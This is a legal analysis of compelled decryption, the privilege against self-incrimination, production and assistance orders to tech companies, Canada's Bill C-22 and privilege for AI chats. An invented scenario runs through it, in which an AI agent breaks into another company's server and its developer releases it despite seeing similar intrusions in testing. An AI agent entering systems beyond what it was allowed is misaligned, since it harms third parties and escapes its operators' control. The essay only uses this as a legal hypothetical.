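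Minteh had argued that the data existed only because he had bought the phones, installed the apps and taken the photographs. The judges did not think this mattered. They also did not mind that the investigators already had enough evidence and so had never tried to break into the phones. This is hard to reconcile with *Funke*, in which the court objected that customs officers had compelled a man to provide documents because they were "unable or unwilling" to get them in another way. The French police may also have been unwilling, rather than unable, to get the data without Minteh's help.

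The court found that the privilege did not cover the data, so it did not weigh the pressure on Minteh against the safeguards. Anna Pivaty, a law professor writing in Fair Trials' *The Right to Silence in the Age of Smartphones*, reads the decision as a finding that the proceedings were fair as a whole, but the judges did not reach that question in their analysis of the privilege. They did mention safeguards when they dealt separately with the right to silence. French law requires the involvement of a judicial authority, a warning about the penalty, proof that the suspect knows the key, and a link between the device and the offence. Forget observes that Belgian law is looser on the last point because it does not require the suspect to have used the phone for the crime.

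*Minteh* supports the outcome of the Belgian cases but not their reasoning. The Court of Cassation held that the code exists independently of the will, while the European court focused on the data rather than the code. The Belgian judges also thought compulsion necessary because the police might never open an encrypted phone without it, whereas the European judges thought the data lay outside the privilege partly because the police could open the phones anyway. If the police cannot open a phone without the code, *Minteh* therefore helps a Belgian prosecutor less than it seems to.

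The court also rejected the complaint as "manifestly ill-founded", a strong description for a question on which European countries had disagreed. According to a Europol report that Forget cites, most EU countries in early 2020 considered such an order contrary to the privilege.

### The objections and possible replies

Javier Escobar Veas and the campaign group Fair Trials both think the court's approach would justify too much. A murder weapon and a body both exist independently of the murderer's will, but few people would accept a law that forced a suspect to reveal where either one is. Escobar Veas asks in Verfassungsblog how forcing someone to reveal the password to a laptop full of incriminating messages is any different.

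The best reply is that the police already have the laptop. A suspect who reveals a password opens an object that they have found and have a legal basis for searching, whereas one who reveals where a body is gives them something they could not otherwise identify and shows that he knows about the killing. Belgium's requirement that investigators already have the device is therefore a real limit on their power. The difficulty partly remains, though, because investigators want the messages, which they can't read and may not know exist.

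Fair Trials also argues that a password differs from blood or DNA in its purpose. Investigators take a blood sample because the blood itself is the evidence, and only the suspect's body can supply it. They want a password only because it leads to something else, which they may be able to reach by other means. Belgian law, for example, allows them to hack a phone. Fair Trials argued that this possibility made compulsion unnecessary, but the European court treated it as one reason the privilege did not apply.

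The court's reasoning is open to Escobar Veas's objection that protection shrinks as forensic tools improve. A suspect with an old phone could have less protection than one whose new phone resists every known tool.

A defender of the decision could answer that the court mentioned forensic access only as an additional point, and that the seizure of the phones was enough. The scope of the privilege would then stay the same whatever tools the police had, but suspects would lose the privilege even for a phone that nobody else could open. A defender could also say that a suspect loses little when the police can open the phone themselves, since they will see the data either way. But then the police have less reason to threaten him with prison for staying silent. Neither reply makes forensic capability a good test of a suspect's rights. The Belgian approach has the advantage of not using it to decide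 whether a code falls within the privilege.

Relying on the seizure also has problems. Escobar Veas points to *Allen v United Kingdom* and *Van Weerelt v Netherlands*, in which the court found no violation even though tax authorities had demanded documents they did not already have. In *Van Weerelt*, the court accepted that only the man himself could provide the information. The purpose of the demands can partly explain these cases, since the authorities in *Van Weerelt* wanted the information to assess tax, not to prove a crime. But the cases still make it harder to argue that possession is the rule behind all the earlier decisions.

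Escobar Veas would replace the test and ask whether the suspect has to participate actively in building the case. Pivaty similarly proposes asking whether the suspect has to perform a mental and voluntary act that gives the authorities evidence they could not otherwise reach. Both proposals explain why a memorised code feels different from a fingerprint. But the Belgian Constitutional Court already used active participation to decide what is protected, and it treated giving a code as unprotected.

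The Dutch Supreme Court used much the same idea in 2021 but drew the line elsewhere. The police had handcuffed a suspect and put his thumb on his phone to unlock it. The court allowed this because he only had to tolerate it, but distinguished it from demanding a passcode, which would require him to make a statement. Fair Trials' submission presented the Dutch courts as a contrast to those of Belgium and England, but the European court's summary of it lists them all as agreeing.

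So courts would still have to decide what counts as participation. They would also have to explain why a driver can be made to blow into a breathalyser, which requires the driver's active cooperation. They could make an exception for bodily samples, but they would have to justify it on grounds other than the person's passivity.

Pivaty also raises a more practical problem. A suspect may claim to have forgotten the code or deny that the phone is his, and *Minteh* gives little guidance on who must prove what. Belgium's Court of Cassation was clearer and put the whole burden on the prosecution. But a suspect who obeys the order supplies that proof himself by showing that he can open the phone. The court described the use of the code as limited, but did not forbid prosecutors to use the fact that the suspect knew it.

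### Ireland's answer: the privilege applies, with immunity

The Irish courts faced that last problem in the case of Yavor Poptoshev. The High Court reasoned much as the Belgian judges did, holding that a password exists independently of the suspect's will once somebody has created it, and that it is neutral even if the contents of the device are not. In November 2025 the Supreme Court reached the same result but rejected this reasoning. It held that the privilege applies to the password and that use immunity satisfies it.

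The immunity means that the prosecution has to prove ownership and use of the device in some other way. *Password protected* (2026), an analysis by the law firm A&L Goodbody, quotes the judgment's comparison with a large locked safe. The police may force the safe open, find the code in a notebook or get it from someone else. If the suspect opens the safe for them, they can use what is inside, but not the fact that the suspect opened it.

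The Irish approach to passwords is more convincing than the Belgian or the European one. It recognises that the suspect is being made to communicate something, and prevents the prosecution from using that communication as evidence. But the immunity does little to hinder the prosecution. A&L Goodbody notes that the contents of the device can themselves prove who used it, and a phone full of someone's photographs and messages will usually do so. Anyone who agrees with the judge in *Shergill* that the real harm lies in what the password opens will find the Irish safeguard too narrow.

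Irish law also doesn't distinguish between giving a code and operating a device, as Belgian law does. In *Yavor Poptoshev v The Director of Public Prosecutions and Others* (2025), the Supreme Court of Ireland upheld a duty to provide the passcode "or to otherwise operate" the computer. A suspect in Dublin may therefore have to unlock a phone personally, which a suspect in Brussels can refuse to do. But the Dublin suspect has a clear guarantee that the prosecution will not use the act of unlocking as evidence, which neither of the 2020 Belgian rulings offers.

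The Irish judges placed great weight on the warrant requirement. The police must satisfy a judge that they have reasonable grounds to search a device's digital contents as well as the home where they expect to find it. The protection this gives depends on how closely judges examine the requests. In England and Wales, where a judge must also approve a demand for a key, Fair Trials reports that all 139 applications in 2019 succeeded. Judges may rarely examine them closely, or the police may apply only when they have a strong case.

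Through his solicitor, Poptoshev had offered to provide the passcodes if the police agreed not to search the devices until both sides had settled how the search would work. The detective said he had no authority to promise this, and Poptoshev then refused to provide them. The maximum penalty for refusing was six months in prison, far less than for the frauds under investigation. According to Irish Legal News, the court saw that this let suspects choose between cooperating and being prosecuted for a much lesser offence. Someone who expects the files to prove a major fraud may prefer six months in prison to handing over the passcodes. Under the Belgian penalties of 2020, prison terms ranged from six months to five years, which made that choice much harder.

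## What can be ordered from third parties

When the police suspect only the customer, the company that served the customer has to rely on objections other than the privilege against self-incrimination. Its chances depend a good deal on how much the police want. They may want the company to:

- hand over records it already holds
- use a tool it already has, for example to search its own systems
- build a tool it lacks

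All three could come up in the invented case, in which a customer's AI agent broke into another company's server. The saved chats are existing records. Finding the relevant ones may require a search tool the operator already uses, and reading the model's activations may require software nobody has written yet.

### Records the company already holds

Canadian police can use a production order under section 487.014 of the Criminal Code to get records from a company. A judge must have reasonable grounds to believe that there has been or will be an offence and that the company has documents or data that will provide evidence of it. The company may have to prepare a new document, such as a table of login times, but only from data that it possesses or controls when it receives the order. An operator that keeps a model's chats and written reasoning could therefore have to hand them over, but the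 order would not cover activations that nobody had saved.

According to Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2026), a company can ask a judge to cancel or change the order if complying would be unreasonable in the circumstances or would disclose information that is privileged or otherwise protected by law. A developer worried about trade secrets would probably have to argue that disclosure was unreasonable.

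Cost is rarely a good argument against a production order. In *Tele-Mobile Co. v. Ontario* (2008), the phone company Telus wanted the police to pay its costs of complying with such orders. The Supreme Court of Canada held that judges could not make the police pay, and that cost excuses a company only if the burden would make compliance unreasonable. A large AI company could hardly show that producing one customer's chats would be that burdensome.

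Canada may soon widen these powers. On June 18, 2026, the House of Commons passed Bill C-22, which deals with police and intelligence access to data. According to *I Obviously Believe It Can*, by the law professor Michael Geist (2026), the Senate passed the bill with amendments on December 3, by 58 votes to 6, and sent it back to the House. It was not yet law in early December.

Part 1 of the bill would create a production order for subscriber information, which includes a customer's name, email address, account numbers and devices. The police would need only reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, a lower standard than reasonable grounds to believe. The order could go to anyone who provides services to the public. Justice officials confirmed that this could include a daycare (Geist, 2026, *Three Fixes for Lawful Access*), so it would also include a company selling access to an AI agent.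 In the invented case, the police could use the order early on to identify the customer who had been running the agent, but it would not give them the chats.

Many AI companies are outside Canada. The bill would let a judge authorise the police to send them a production request, and Public Safety Canada gives OpenAI as an example of a company that could receive one. But the request could cover only subscriber information and transmission data, such as the time and origin of a message. To get chats from an American company, the police would need the company to help voluntarily, help from the American authorities or an ordinary production order. British Columbia's Court of Appeal allowed such an order against the American website Craigslist in *British Columbia (Attorney General) v. Brecknell* (2018), because Craigslist did business in the province online. A judge in Newfoundland and Labrador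 disagreed with that approach the same year.

Belgium's courts had already faced this problem with Yahoo. In 2007 a prosecutor in Dendermonde asked the American company to identify the users of email accounts linked to fraud. Yahoo had no office in Belgium and told the prosecutor to go through the United States government. A trial court convicted Yahoo of failing to cooperate. Two appeal courts acquitted it, but the Court of Cassation overturned each acquittal. A third appeal court fined Yahoo €44,000, and the Court of Cassation upheld the conviction in December 2015.

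The court reasoned that Yahoo had chosen to take part in Belgian economic life, for instance by using a .be web address and showing advertisements aimed at local users. Belgium could therefore require Yahoo to hand over the data without sending anyone to the United States. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that sells subscriptions in Belgium, wherever it keeps its chat logs. But convicting a company does not guarantee that it will hand over the records, and a fine of that size would do little to deter one determined to resist.

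### Tools the company already has

In Canada, judges can also make assistance orders against people who are not suspects, such as an order for a phone company to connect a wiretap. Section 487.02, which authorizes these orders, does not mention cost, and the procedure for contesting production orders does not cover assistance orders. A company therefore has fewer specific protections against an order to do technical work than against an order to produce a document.

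In the invented case, a judge with a warrant for the operator's records could order its engineers to find every session in which the agent had contacted the victim's server. The judge's power to make them run an existing interpretation tool on saved activations is less certain. The operator could argue that the police have carried out their warrant once they have the activations, and that interpreting them is a separate job for an expert. The police could reply that they still cannot read what they were authorised to search, as with an encrypted file. That reply is persuasive for encryption because a correct key recovers the exact text, but less so for activations because the tool produces an interpretation that may be wrong.

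The Belgian cooperation duty covers this kind of work more explicitly. An investigating judge cannot make the Antwerp customer search the account, but could order one of the operator's employees to do it. The suspect's exemption from searching therefore gives little practical protection when the evidence is on a company's servers.

Employees have to comply only as far as their means allow. This limit clearly excuses someone who lacks the necessary access or skill, but it is harder to apply to a company that could hire people or write software in order to comply. The most natural reading is that the company must use the means it already has, since the government justified the duty by citing expertise that the police lacked.

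American courts have looked more closely at how much help a company owes. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the company to help the FBI install a device that recorded the numbers suspected gamblers dialled. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their work. The court found that the company was closely enough connected to the investigation, since the suspects were using its lines. It also found that the company could help easily, because it regularly used such devices itself, and that the FBI had no other practical way to do the surveillance. The court warned that judges could not impose unreasonable burdens on third parties.

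A company that is able to do the work may still successfully dispute the legal basis for an order. In February 2016 James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, refused to order Apple to extract data from a drug suspect's iPhone. The phone ran an older operating system that Apple could get past, and Apple had done so for the authorities many times. Orenstein held that the All Writs Act did not give him the power to issue the order, partly because Congress had considered such help without requiring it. His ruling did not bind other courts.

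### Apple and a tool that did not exist

The best-known dispute over building a new tool began two weeks before the Brooklyn ruling. In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with the police. The FBI recovered Farook's work iPhone but did not know the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. No suspect's rights prevented the search, because Farook was dead and the county government that owned the phone had agreed to it.

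On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate judge used the All Writs Act to order Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone. Apple was to provide software, for that phone only, that would switch off automatic erasure, let the FBI enter passcode guesses electronically and remove the delays between guesses. The FBI would do the guessing, and Apple could keep the software on its own premises.

Apple objected that it had no such software and would have to write an altered version of its operating system. It estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to do this. The government considered this a modest burden for so large a company. Apple replied that the burden was much wider, because other investigators would demand the same help and the software could weaken the security of other iPhones if it leaked.

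Both sides could draw on *New York Telephone*. Apple made the phone, controlled the software it would accept and was better placed to help than anyone else. But the phone company only had to provide equipment and services it used in its ordinary business, whereas Apple would have had to make something it considered harmful to its customers. If ability to help were enough, a court could order any company to redesign its product whenever the police found the existing design inconvenient. The size of the burden therefore matters less than whether a legislature has given judges the power to order such changes. The All Writs Act is a weak basis for that power because it does not address what a company may have to build.

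No court decided the point. The day before the hearing, the government said an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later it reported success and asked the judge to withdraw the order. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not tried every available option before going to court. Judges considering a similar order against an AI developer would have good reason to ask whether outside specialists could do the work instead.

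### Forced programming as compelled speech

Apple also argued that the order violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and generally stops the government from making people express views they do not hold. American courts have treated computer code as speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas to one another. Apple said the order would make it write code that contradicted its belief in strong security for its customers. iPhones accept only operating software that Apple has digitally signed, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Apple, argued that forcing the company to sign the new software would make it endorse something it opposed.

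This argument has several weaknesses. The software had no audience because it was meant to change how one phone behaved, and nobody would have taken it for Apple's opinion about security. The order also specified what the software must do but let Apple decide how to write it. One of Apple's main precedents, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), accepted that code is speech but still upheld a ban on distributing a program that decrypted DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. A court could similarly treat an order to write code as a rule about conduct that affects speech only incidentally.

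Apple's compelled-speech argument is also too broad. Companies often have to write a database query or prepare a document to comply with an order for records, and if all such writing were compelled speech of the most protected kind, they could resist routine requests. Apple could answer that retrieving existing facts differs from creating a product it thinks dangerous, but that difference depends on the burden and the danger, not on whether code is speech.

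In Canada, the Charter's freedom of expression also protects people from forced expression, but courts can allow reasonable limits on it. In *Slaight Communications v. Davidson* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring an employer to write a reference letter containing specified facts about a dismissed employee. A developer ordered to write investigative software could object on this ground, but the court would weigh the objection against the purpose of the order.

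The objection would be stronger if the police made a developer's researchers sign a report on what a model's activations meant. The report would give human readers the researchers' opinion on a disputed scientific question. Courts compel witnesses to state facts they know, but a researcher who thinks the evidence is inconclusive has a stronger objection to being made to endorse a conclusion than an engineer has to being made to write a program.

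### When a company chose not to have the means

Apple's position raises a difficulty for any rule that excuses companies from doing what they can't, because a company can design its service so that it never has the means to help. Skype, then based in Luxembourg, tried to rely on such an inability after an investigating judge in Mechelen, Belgium, ordered it in 2012 to help intercept the communications of a suspect in an organised crime case. Skype supplied some account information but said it had no technical means of intercepting the calls and that Luxembourg law governed what it could do.

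A Belgian court fined Skype €30,000, an appeal court upheld the fine, and the Court of Cassation rejected the company's final appeal in February 2019. The courts did not accept technical impossibility as an excuse, because Skype had created it by the way it organised its service. A company that offered communications to people in Belgium had to arrange its business so it could obey Belgian law.

*Skype* concerned the rules on interception, not article 88quater, so it does not decide what "as far as their means allow" requires under the cooperation duty. It also depended on a duty that already applied to communications providers. An AI developer has a better excuse when no law requires it to keep activations or build a tool for reading them. If a law did, the reasoning in *Skype* would be a greater threat to the developer, which could no longer avoid the duty by leaving the tool out of its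 design.

### Canada's plan to require tools in advance

Part 2 of Bill C-22 would let the Canadian government order companies to develop access tools before any particular investigation needs them. The police would still need a warrant or other legal authority to obtain information, but a company could no longer respond that its systems were unable to provide it.

*Bill C-22* (2026), as passed by the House of Commons of Canada, defines an electronic service as one that involves creating, storing, processing or making available information in digital or other intangible form. A company that provides such a service to people in Canada, or carries on any of its business there, is an electronic service provider. The definition does not name AI, but a chatbot or agent plainly fits it. A developer that only publishes a model's weights for others to download may also be a provider, since it makes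 information available, though it might argue that publishing a file is not a service.

The definition is deliberately broad, and it has attracted ridicule and criticism. Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026), in *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part I*, point out that its words could literally cover a calculator, a sundial and a Magic 8-Ball. They think the country urgently needs a better law on access to digital evidence, but they object mainly that the bill lets the government decide which companies have to build anything.

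The government can do this in two ways. Cabinet can list classes of "core providers" and make regulations for them. The Minister of Public Safety can also issue an order to any single provider, lasting up to two years. The Minister must first hear from the company and get approval from the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent reviewer. The order can require the company to develop tools for "extracting and organizing" information that the authorities may lawfully access. The company generally cannot reveal that it has received the order.

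The bill lets the government impose obligations on providers, but only on matters it lists and only to help the authorities use access powers they already have. Khoo, Robertson and Israel (2026) therefore somewhat overstate the power when they warn, in *(Un)forced Errors*, that the government could impose any obligation on any provider. Still, the list is broad, and a minister could plausibly order an operator to build a tool that extracts a customer's saved written reasoning. An order to build a tool for interpreting activations would be more doubtful, since the developer could argue that the bill covers access to information and not the research needed to understand it.

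The bill also limits what companies can be required to keep. Regulations can require them to retain metadata for up to six months, but not the content of what they transmit, people's browsing history or their social media activity. A developer could use this limit to resist an order to save every customer's activations, because activations can reveal the content of a conversation. The government might answer that an order to build a recording tool requires a technical capability, not data retention. A court should be reluctant to accept this argument, because it would let the government avoid a limit that Parliament plainly meant to impose.

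The exception for systemic vulnerabilities is the bill's main protection for companies. A provider does not have to comply with an order if doing so would weaken its authentication, encryption or other specified protections in a way that gives unauthorised people a credible chance of reaching secure information. The definition excludes risks that affect only people who are the subject of a warrant or similar authority. Geist (2026) reports in *Doubling Down on Metadata* that a Senate committee kept this exclusion in its November review of the bill, though it removed the requirement to base the risk on international technical standards and added risks of data alteration. He argues that the exclusion could allow orders to build access into a system.

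Public Safety Canada told its minister that providers would not have to obey an order they assessed as creating such a weakness. Under the text, however, the exemption depends on whether complying would actually create the weakness, not on whether the company believes it would. A company that refuses an order because of a mistaken assessment could face a penalty of up to $250,000 a day, or a fine of up to $500,000 on conviction, so smaller AI companies in particular may prefer to comply.

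The exception probably helps an AI developer less than it would have helped Apple, because a tool that reads activations need not weaken anyone's password or encryption, even if customers find it more intrusive than a search of their chats. The protection might be incomplete even for Apple. In *Ottawa Reboots Its Lawful Access Bill*, which discusses an earlier version of the bill, Robert Diab suggests that the exception would protect a service such as iCloud but might not stop an order to modify the iPhone itself, though he wonders whether this reading is too far-fetched.

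The bill separately says that a provider need not decrypt a customer's information unless the provider supplied the encryption and has what it needs to undo it. On the last day of Senate debate, Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed that Part 2 never compel a provider to decrypt information or weaken its protections. The Senate rejected the proposal 49 to 13. Another senator defended the decryption clause, saying it followed an American wiretapping law. Geist objects that the American law excludes messaging services, which the Canadian bill covers.

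The Senate added a requirement that every obligation be necessary and proportionate. This would give an AI company a much better basis for challenging an order to build an expensive tool of uncertain value. But the government opposes the requirement, and the House may remove it.

### A privilege for conversations with AI

Companies can resist disclosing privileged information even when they have no other good objection, so it matters whether customers' conversations with an AI deserve their own privilege. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for an "AI privilege" in June 2025 and compared talking to an AI with talking to a lawyer or doctor. OpenAI was then fighting a court order to preserve chat logs, issued in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times.

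People ask chatbots about illnesses, marriages and legal trouble, and some of them cannot afford a professional. Supporters of protecting these conversations make a serious argument that people may not ask for help at all if they expect the police to read their questions. Legal systems protect conversations with lawyers for much the same reason, even though the protection sometimes hides useful evidence.

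A lawyer owes duties to the client and can lose the right to practise for breaking them. An AI company usually has no comparable duty, and its terms often allow it to use or disclose what customers write. A broad privilege for chatbot conversations could also help the company hide evidence of its product's failures, for example when a family sues over advice that a chatbot gave. A better privilege would belong to the customer, who could waive it, and would cover only conversations seeking the kind of help that is already confidential when a professional gives it.

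In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the American judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to work on his possible defence and later shared the results with his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned that Claude was not a lawyer, that Anthropic's privacy policy did not promise confidentiality, and that Heppner had not acted on his lawyers' instructions. He left open whether the privilege could apply if a lawyer had told the client to use the tool.

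Canadian judges have more freedom to recognise a new privilege because they can do so case by case. They ask whether the conversation began in confidence, whether confidentiality is essential to the relationship, whether the community wants to foster that relationship, and whether disclosure would do more harm than good. Someone who confided in a chatbot about an illness might meet most of these conditions, but would find it hard to show that the conversation began in confidence if the provider's terms permit disclosure.

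The customer in the invented case would have little chance of keeping the chats from the police. Even lawyer-client privilege does not protect conversations meant to further a crime, and the police want the chats because they may contain the instruction to break into the server. If the customer had also asked the agent for legal advice after the break-in, that exchange would have a better claim to protection. A judge who recognised the claim could exclude that exchange from the production order and still make the operator hand over the rest.

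## When the company or its staff are the suspects

A company that helps with a case against its customer can become a target itself. In the invented case, the police might learn that the developer had seen its agent enter outside servers during testing and had released it anyway. They would then want the company's records and its engineers' explanations as evidence against the company. OpenAI already faces a criminal investigation in Florida, though over a chatbot's messages, not a break-in.

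The comparison with passwords is much weaker when the suspect is a company. Shergill and Minteh were individuals, whereas an AI developer is normally a corporation. Courts in Canada, the European Union and the United States give corporations either a narrower privilege against self-incrimination or none. The developer's engineers and executives keep their own rights, but those rights protect them and not their employer.

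### Canada: a company cannot be a witness

In the leading Canadian case, *Canada v. Amway of Canada Ltd* (1986), the government sued the direct-selling company Amway for penalties under the Customs Act and wanted to question one of its officers before the trial. The Federal Court of Appeal refused to allow this because it treated Amway as a person charged with an offence, whom section 11(c) of the Charter protects from having to be a witness.

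In *Her Majesty the Queen v. Amway Corporation*, the Supreme Court of Canada reversed that ruling in January 1989. Justice John Sopinka reasoned that section 11(c) protects individuals from the affront to their dignity and privacy when the prosecution makes them supply evidence against themselves. A corporation can testify only through people, and an officer who answers questions is the witness. The prosecution can therefore make senior officers testify against their company, as *The Non-compellability of Accused Persons at Their Own Trials* explains.

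Canadian law took much the same view before the Charter existed. The Canadian Competition Policy Record describes an earlier Supreme Court decision that a company does not incriminate itself when one of its managers gives damaging evidence. Justice Julien Chouinard noted that six American judgments agreed.

Sopinka's reasoning is convincing if the privilege exists only to protect dignity, but less so if it also exists to make the state prove its case without the accused's help, because a company can face a ruinous fine and has to defend itself like anyone else.

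Downes based his decision in *Shergill* on section 7, so a developer's lawyers would look there next, but they would find little help. In *Irwin Toy v. Quebec* (1989), the Supreme Court held that only human beings have the life, liberty and security of the person that section 7 protects. A company can use the section only indirectly. Under *R v Wholesale Travel Group* (1991), a company facing a charge can argue that the law behind the charge violates the rights of human beings, since no court should convict anyone under an invalid law. A developer charged with disobeying a disclosure statute could therefore argue that the statute violates the rights of individual engineers, but it could not use section 7 to resist a valid order for its own records.

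### When a Canadian regulator turns to prosecution

Regulators often have inspection powers that the police lack, because legislatures expect regulated businesses to cooperate with them. A regulator could pass what it collects to the police, who would then get evidence without meeting the usual conditions for a warrant. The main Canadian limit on this comes from a tax case.

Warren Jarvis, an Alberta farmer, kept selling his wife's art after she died. In early 1994 an anonymous informant suggested that he had left the sales off his tax returns. An auditor asked for his records and questioned him in April, without warning him that he might face prosecution. She concluded that he had failed to report a great deal of income, and on May 4 she sent the file to the tax department's criminal investigators. When asked how the audit was going, she deliberately kept the referral from him.

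In *R. v. Jarvis* (2002), the Supreme Court of Canada held that tax officials must stop using their audit powers once the "predominant purpose" of an inquiry is to determine criminal liability. From then on, they need a search warrant and must caution the taxpayer before questioning him. Suspicion alone, even on reasonable grounds, does not change the purpose of an inquiry. Judges also consider the officials' conduct, such as whether the auditor was acting as an agent for the investigators, and whether the evidence she wanted was relevant only to guilt.

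Investigators may use whatever the auditors lawfully collected before the criminal investigation began. An audit can continue alongside the investigation, but investigators cannot use anything the auditors obtain through their audit powers after the investigation starts. The court found that the criminal investigation of Jarvis had not begun before May 4. The prosecution could therefore use the records he handed over in April, but not the bank records that an investigator demanded under audit powers in early 1995.

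Jarvis was an individual, and the court relied partly on section 7, which would not protect a company. But the court also interpreted the Income Tax Act, concluding that the audit powers did not extend to prosecuting suspected offences because Parliament had created a separate warrant procedure for them. A company can make the same kind of argument, because it concerns the limits of an official's power rather than the recipient's dignity. According to a digest of *R. v. Jarvis (W.J.)*, the limit also covers demands to third parties.

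*Jarvis* is therefore more useful to an AI developer than *Amway*, provided the regulator's statute separates inspection from prosecution in a similar way. If a regulator demands test records to decide whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, the police could probably use those records later. The police probably could not use them if the regulator made the demand because the police had asked it to. The rule's weakness is that it gives a regulator who suspects a crime a reason to collect as much as possible before referring the file.

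### The European Union: facts but no confession

The European Union gives companies a narrow protection that the Court of Justice developed in competition cases. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, suspected the chemicals company Orkem of fixing prices and sent it a long list of questions. Orkem objected that answering would incriminate it.

In 1989 the court held that a company must supply facts and documents even when they could prove that it broke the law. But the Commission has to prove the infringement, so it cannot force the company to admit one. In *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*, the court allowed questions about the circumstances of meetings between producers and who had attended. It rejected a demand for details of every step the company had considered or taken to support the price initiatives, because an answer would have amounted to a confession. The Court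 of Justice (1989) decided a case brought by the Belgian company Solvay on the same day and on the same grounds. It added that the Commission may keep asking for information even when it already has proof, for example to learn how long an infringement lasted.

A later case applied the rule to questions that asked for explanations. The Commission believed Mannesmann, a German maker of steel tubes, had attended meetings of a "Europe-Japan Club" of producers. It asked for dates, participants, travel papers and minutes. If Mannesmann could not find the documents for a meeting, it was to describe the meeting's purpose and what the producers had decided. In *Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001), the Court of First Instance upheld the request for facts and documents but struck down the request for descriptions. It also struck down a question about how certain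 agreements related to the club's decisions, because Mannesmann would have had to assess decisions the Commission suspected were illegal.

The distinction is smaller than it sounds, because a complete list of secret meetings, with the names of everyone present, can prove a cartel about as well as a confession can. The court answered that Mannesmann could still argue later that the facts meant something different. The company can therefore still explain itself, but it has to supply most of the evidence. Frank Meyer, a law professor at Heidelberg, calls the protection hollowed out and finds it difficult to tell what it covers. He adds in *Duties to cooperate and their limits under the case law* (2023) that the court has not settled whether the same rule applies to companies outside competition law, though he thinks it may spread.

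### The unsettled position in Strasbourg and Belgium

The European Court of Human Rights has never decided whether companies have the privilege, according to Meyer. Its decisions on passwords and documents all concerned individuals.

A company has a reasonable case for claiming the privilege. The court already gives companies other parts of the right to a fair trial, such as access to an independent court. It has also justified the privilege partly by the presumption of innocence, which requires the prosecution to prove its case whether the accused is a company or a person. Meyer thinks lower protection for companies would be defensible only if the privilege were essentially about respecting human will. But the court has put the will of the accused at the centre of its test since *Saunders*, which makes the argument harder for companies.

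Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court took a middle position in March 2021. It accepted that a company can invoke the privilege in competition proceedings, but only to protect its ability to defend itself, not for the sake of human dignity. Mondaq's *Swiss Federal Supreme Court limits privilege against self-incrimination in antitrust proceedings* reports that the judges therefore saw no reason to extend the protection to former members of a company's governing bodies. The Swiss court was more careful than the Canadian one because it considered what the privilege does for a company before deciding how much of it the company should have.

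Even winning at the European Court of Human Rights might not help a company much, because prosecutions of companies usually depend most on documents, and the court has become less willing to protect those. In *De Legé v. the Netherlands* (2022), it held that the privilege against self-incrimination did not cover bank documents that a man had handed over under a judge's order and the threat of heavy penalties. A developer's saved chats and test logs look much like those documents.

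The EU directive on the presumption of innocence, which Belgium's Court of Cassation quoted in its password ruling, does not help companies either. The European Parliament wanted it to cover them, but the member states and the Commission refused. *The Directive on the Presumption of Innocence* criticises them for relying on competition cases such as *Orkem*, because the directive is about criminal trials and EU law does not class competition fines as criminal. The article also says that any right to silence for companies would raise the practical problem of deciding whose silence counts as the company's.

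Belgium prosecutes companies, and its criminal law in principle treats them like people. No known ruling of its highest courts decides whether an accused company may stay silent. *Rechtspersonen en hun zwijgrecht*, an article in Dutch from KU Leuven, argues that companies should have this right because any company the state can prosecute must be as free as an individual to choose its defence. The article adds that a company's silence would not make prosecution impossible.

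Article 88quater makes the gap more important. A suspected company would be unlikely to escape the information duty, since Belgian courts already let investigators demand an access code from a human suspect. It could claim the suspect's exemption from the cooperation duty, which would stop an investigating judge from making the company search its own systems. But the judge could try to order an individual engineer to do the search, because the article exempts the suspect and close relatives but does not mention the suspect's employees. The exemption would do little to protect a company unless a court treated the engineer's work as the company's own.

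### The United States: no privilege for companies

The US Supreme Court decided in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. *The Fifth Amendment Privilege* explains that the same rule applies to unions and partnerships, but that a sole proprietor keeps the privilege. A programmer who sells an AI agent as a sole proprietor might therefore be able to resist a demand that would succeed against the same programmer's company.

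The rule also binds the people who keep a company's records. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a businessman refused to produce the records of two companies he controlled because handing them over would incriminate him. The Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four, holding that he kept the records as the companies' representative and had to produce them in that role. Prosecutors could not tell the jury in his own trial that he had produced the records, but they could still use the contents against him.

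This compromise resembles the immunity that Ireland later gave Poptoshev for his password and has the same limit, but it applies only to producing records. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), the court had held that a union official did not have to testify about where missing records were if his answers might incriminate him. An American engineer may therefore have to hand over the company's files but still be entitled to say nothing about them.

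### When an employee can refuse to answer

A Canadian employee whom the police suspect has the same right to silence as any other suspect, and the Crown cannot call an accused person as a witness at their own trial. But in R.J.S., the Supreme Court of Canada held in 1995 that prosecutors could make a person testify at someone else's trial even though he faced a separate charge. Section 13 of the Charter prevented them from using his testimony against him at his own trial, though a witness who lies can still be charged with perjury.

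Section 13 provides use immunity, but the judges also had to consider derivative use immunity. If an engineer testifies that she copied some activations to a drive in a storage unit, the police may then collect the drive. Use immunity keeps her testimony out of a later trial against her, and derivative use immunity can keep the drive out as well.

The judges disagreed about how to protect witnesses. Justice Frank Iacobucci wanted them to testify and then receive derivative use immunity. Four of his colleagues preferred to excuse some witnesses from testifying. The court combined the two approaches later that year in *British Columbia Securities Commission v. Branch*. A witness need not testify if the main purpose of the questioning is to obtain evidence against that witness. Otherwise the witness must answer but gets both use immunity and derivative use immunity. If the witness later faces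 trial and shows a plausible link between the testimony and some piece of evidence, the prosecution must show that it would have found that evidence anyway. In *R. v. Brown (J.D.)* (2002), the Supreme Court of Canada held that people get the same two immunities when a court discloses their private conversations with a lawyer to help another person's defence.

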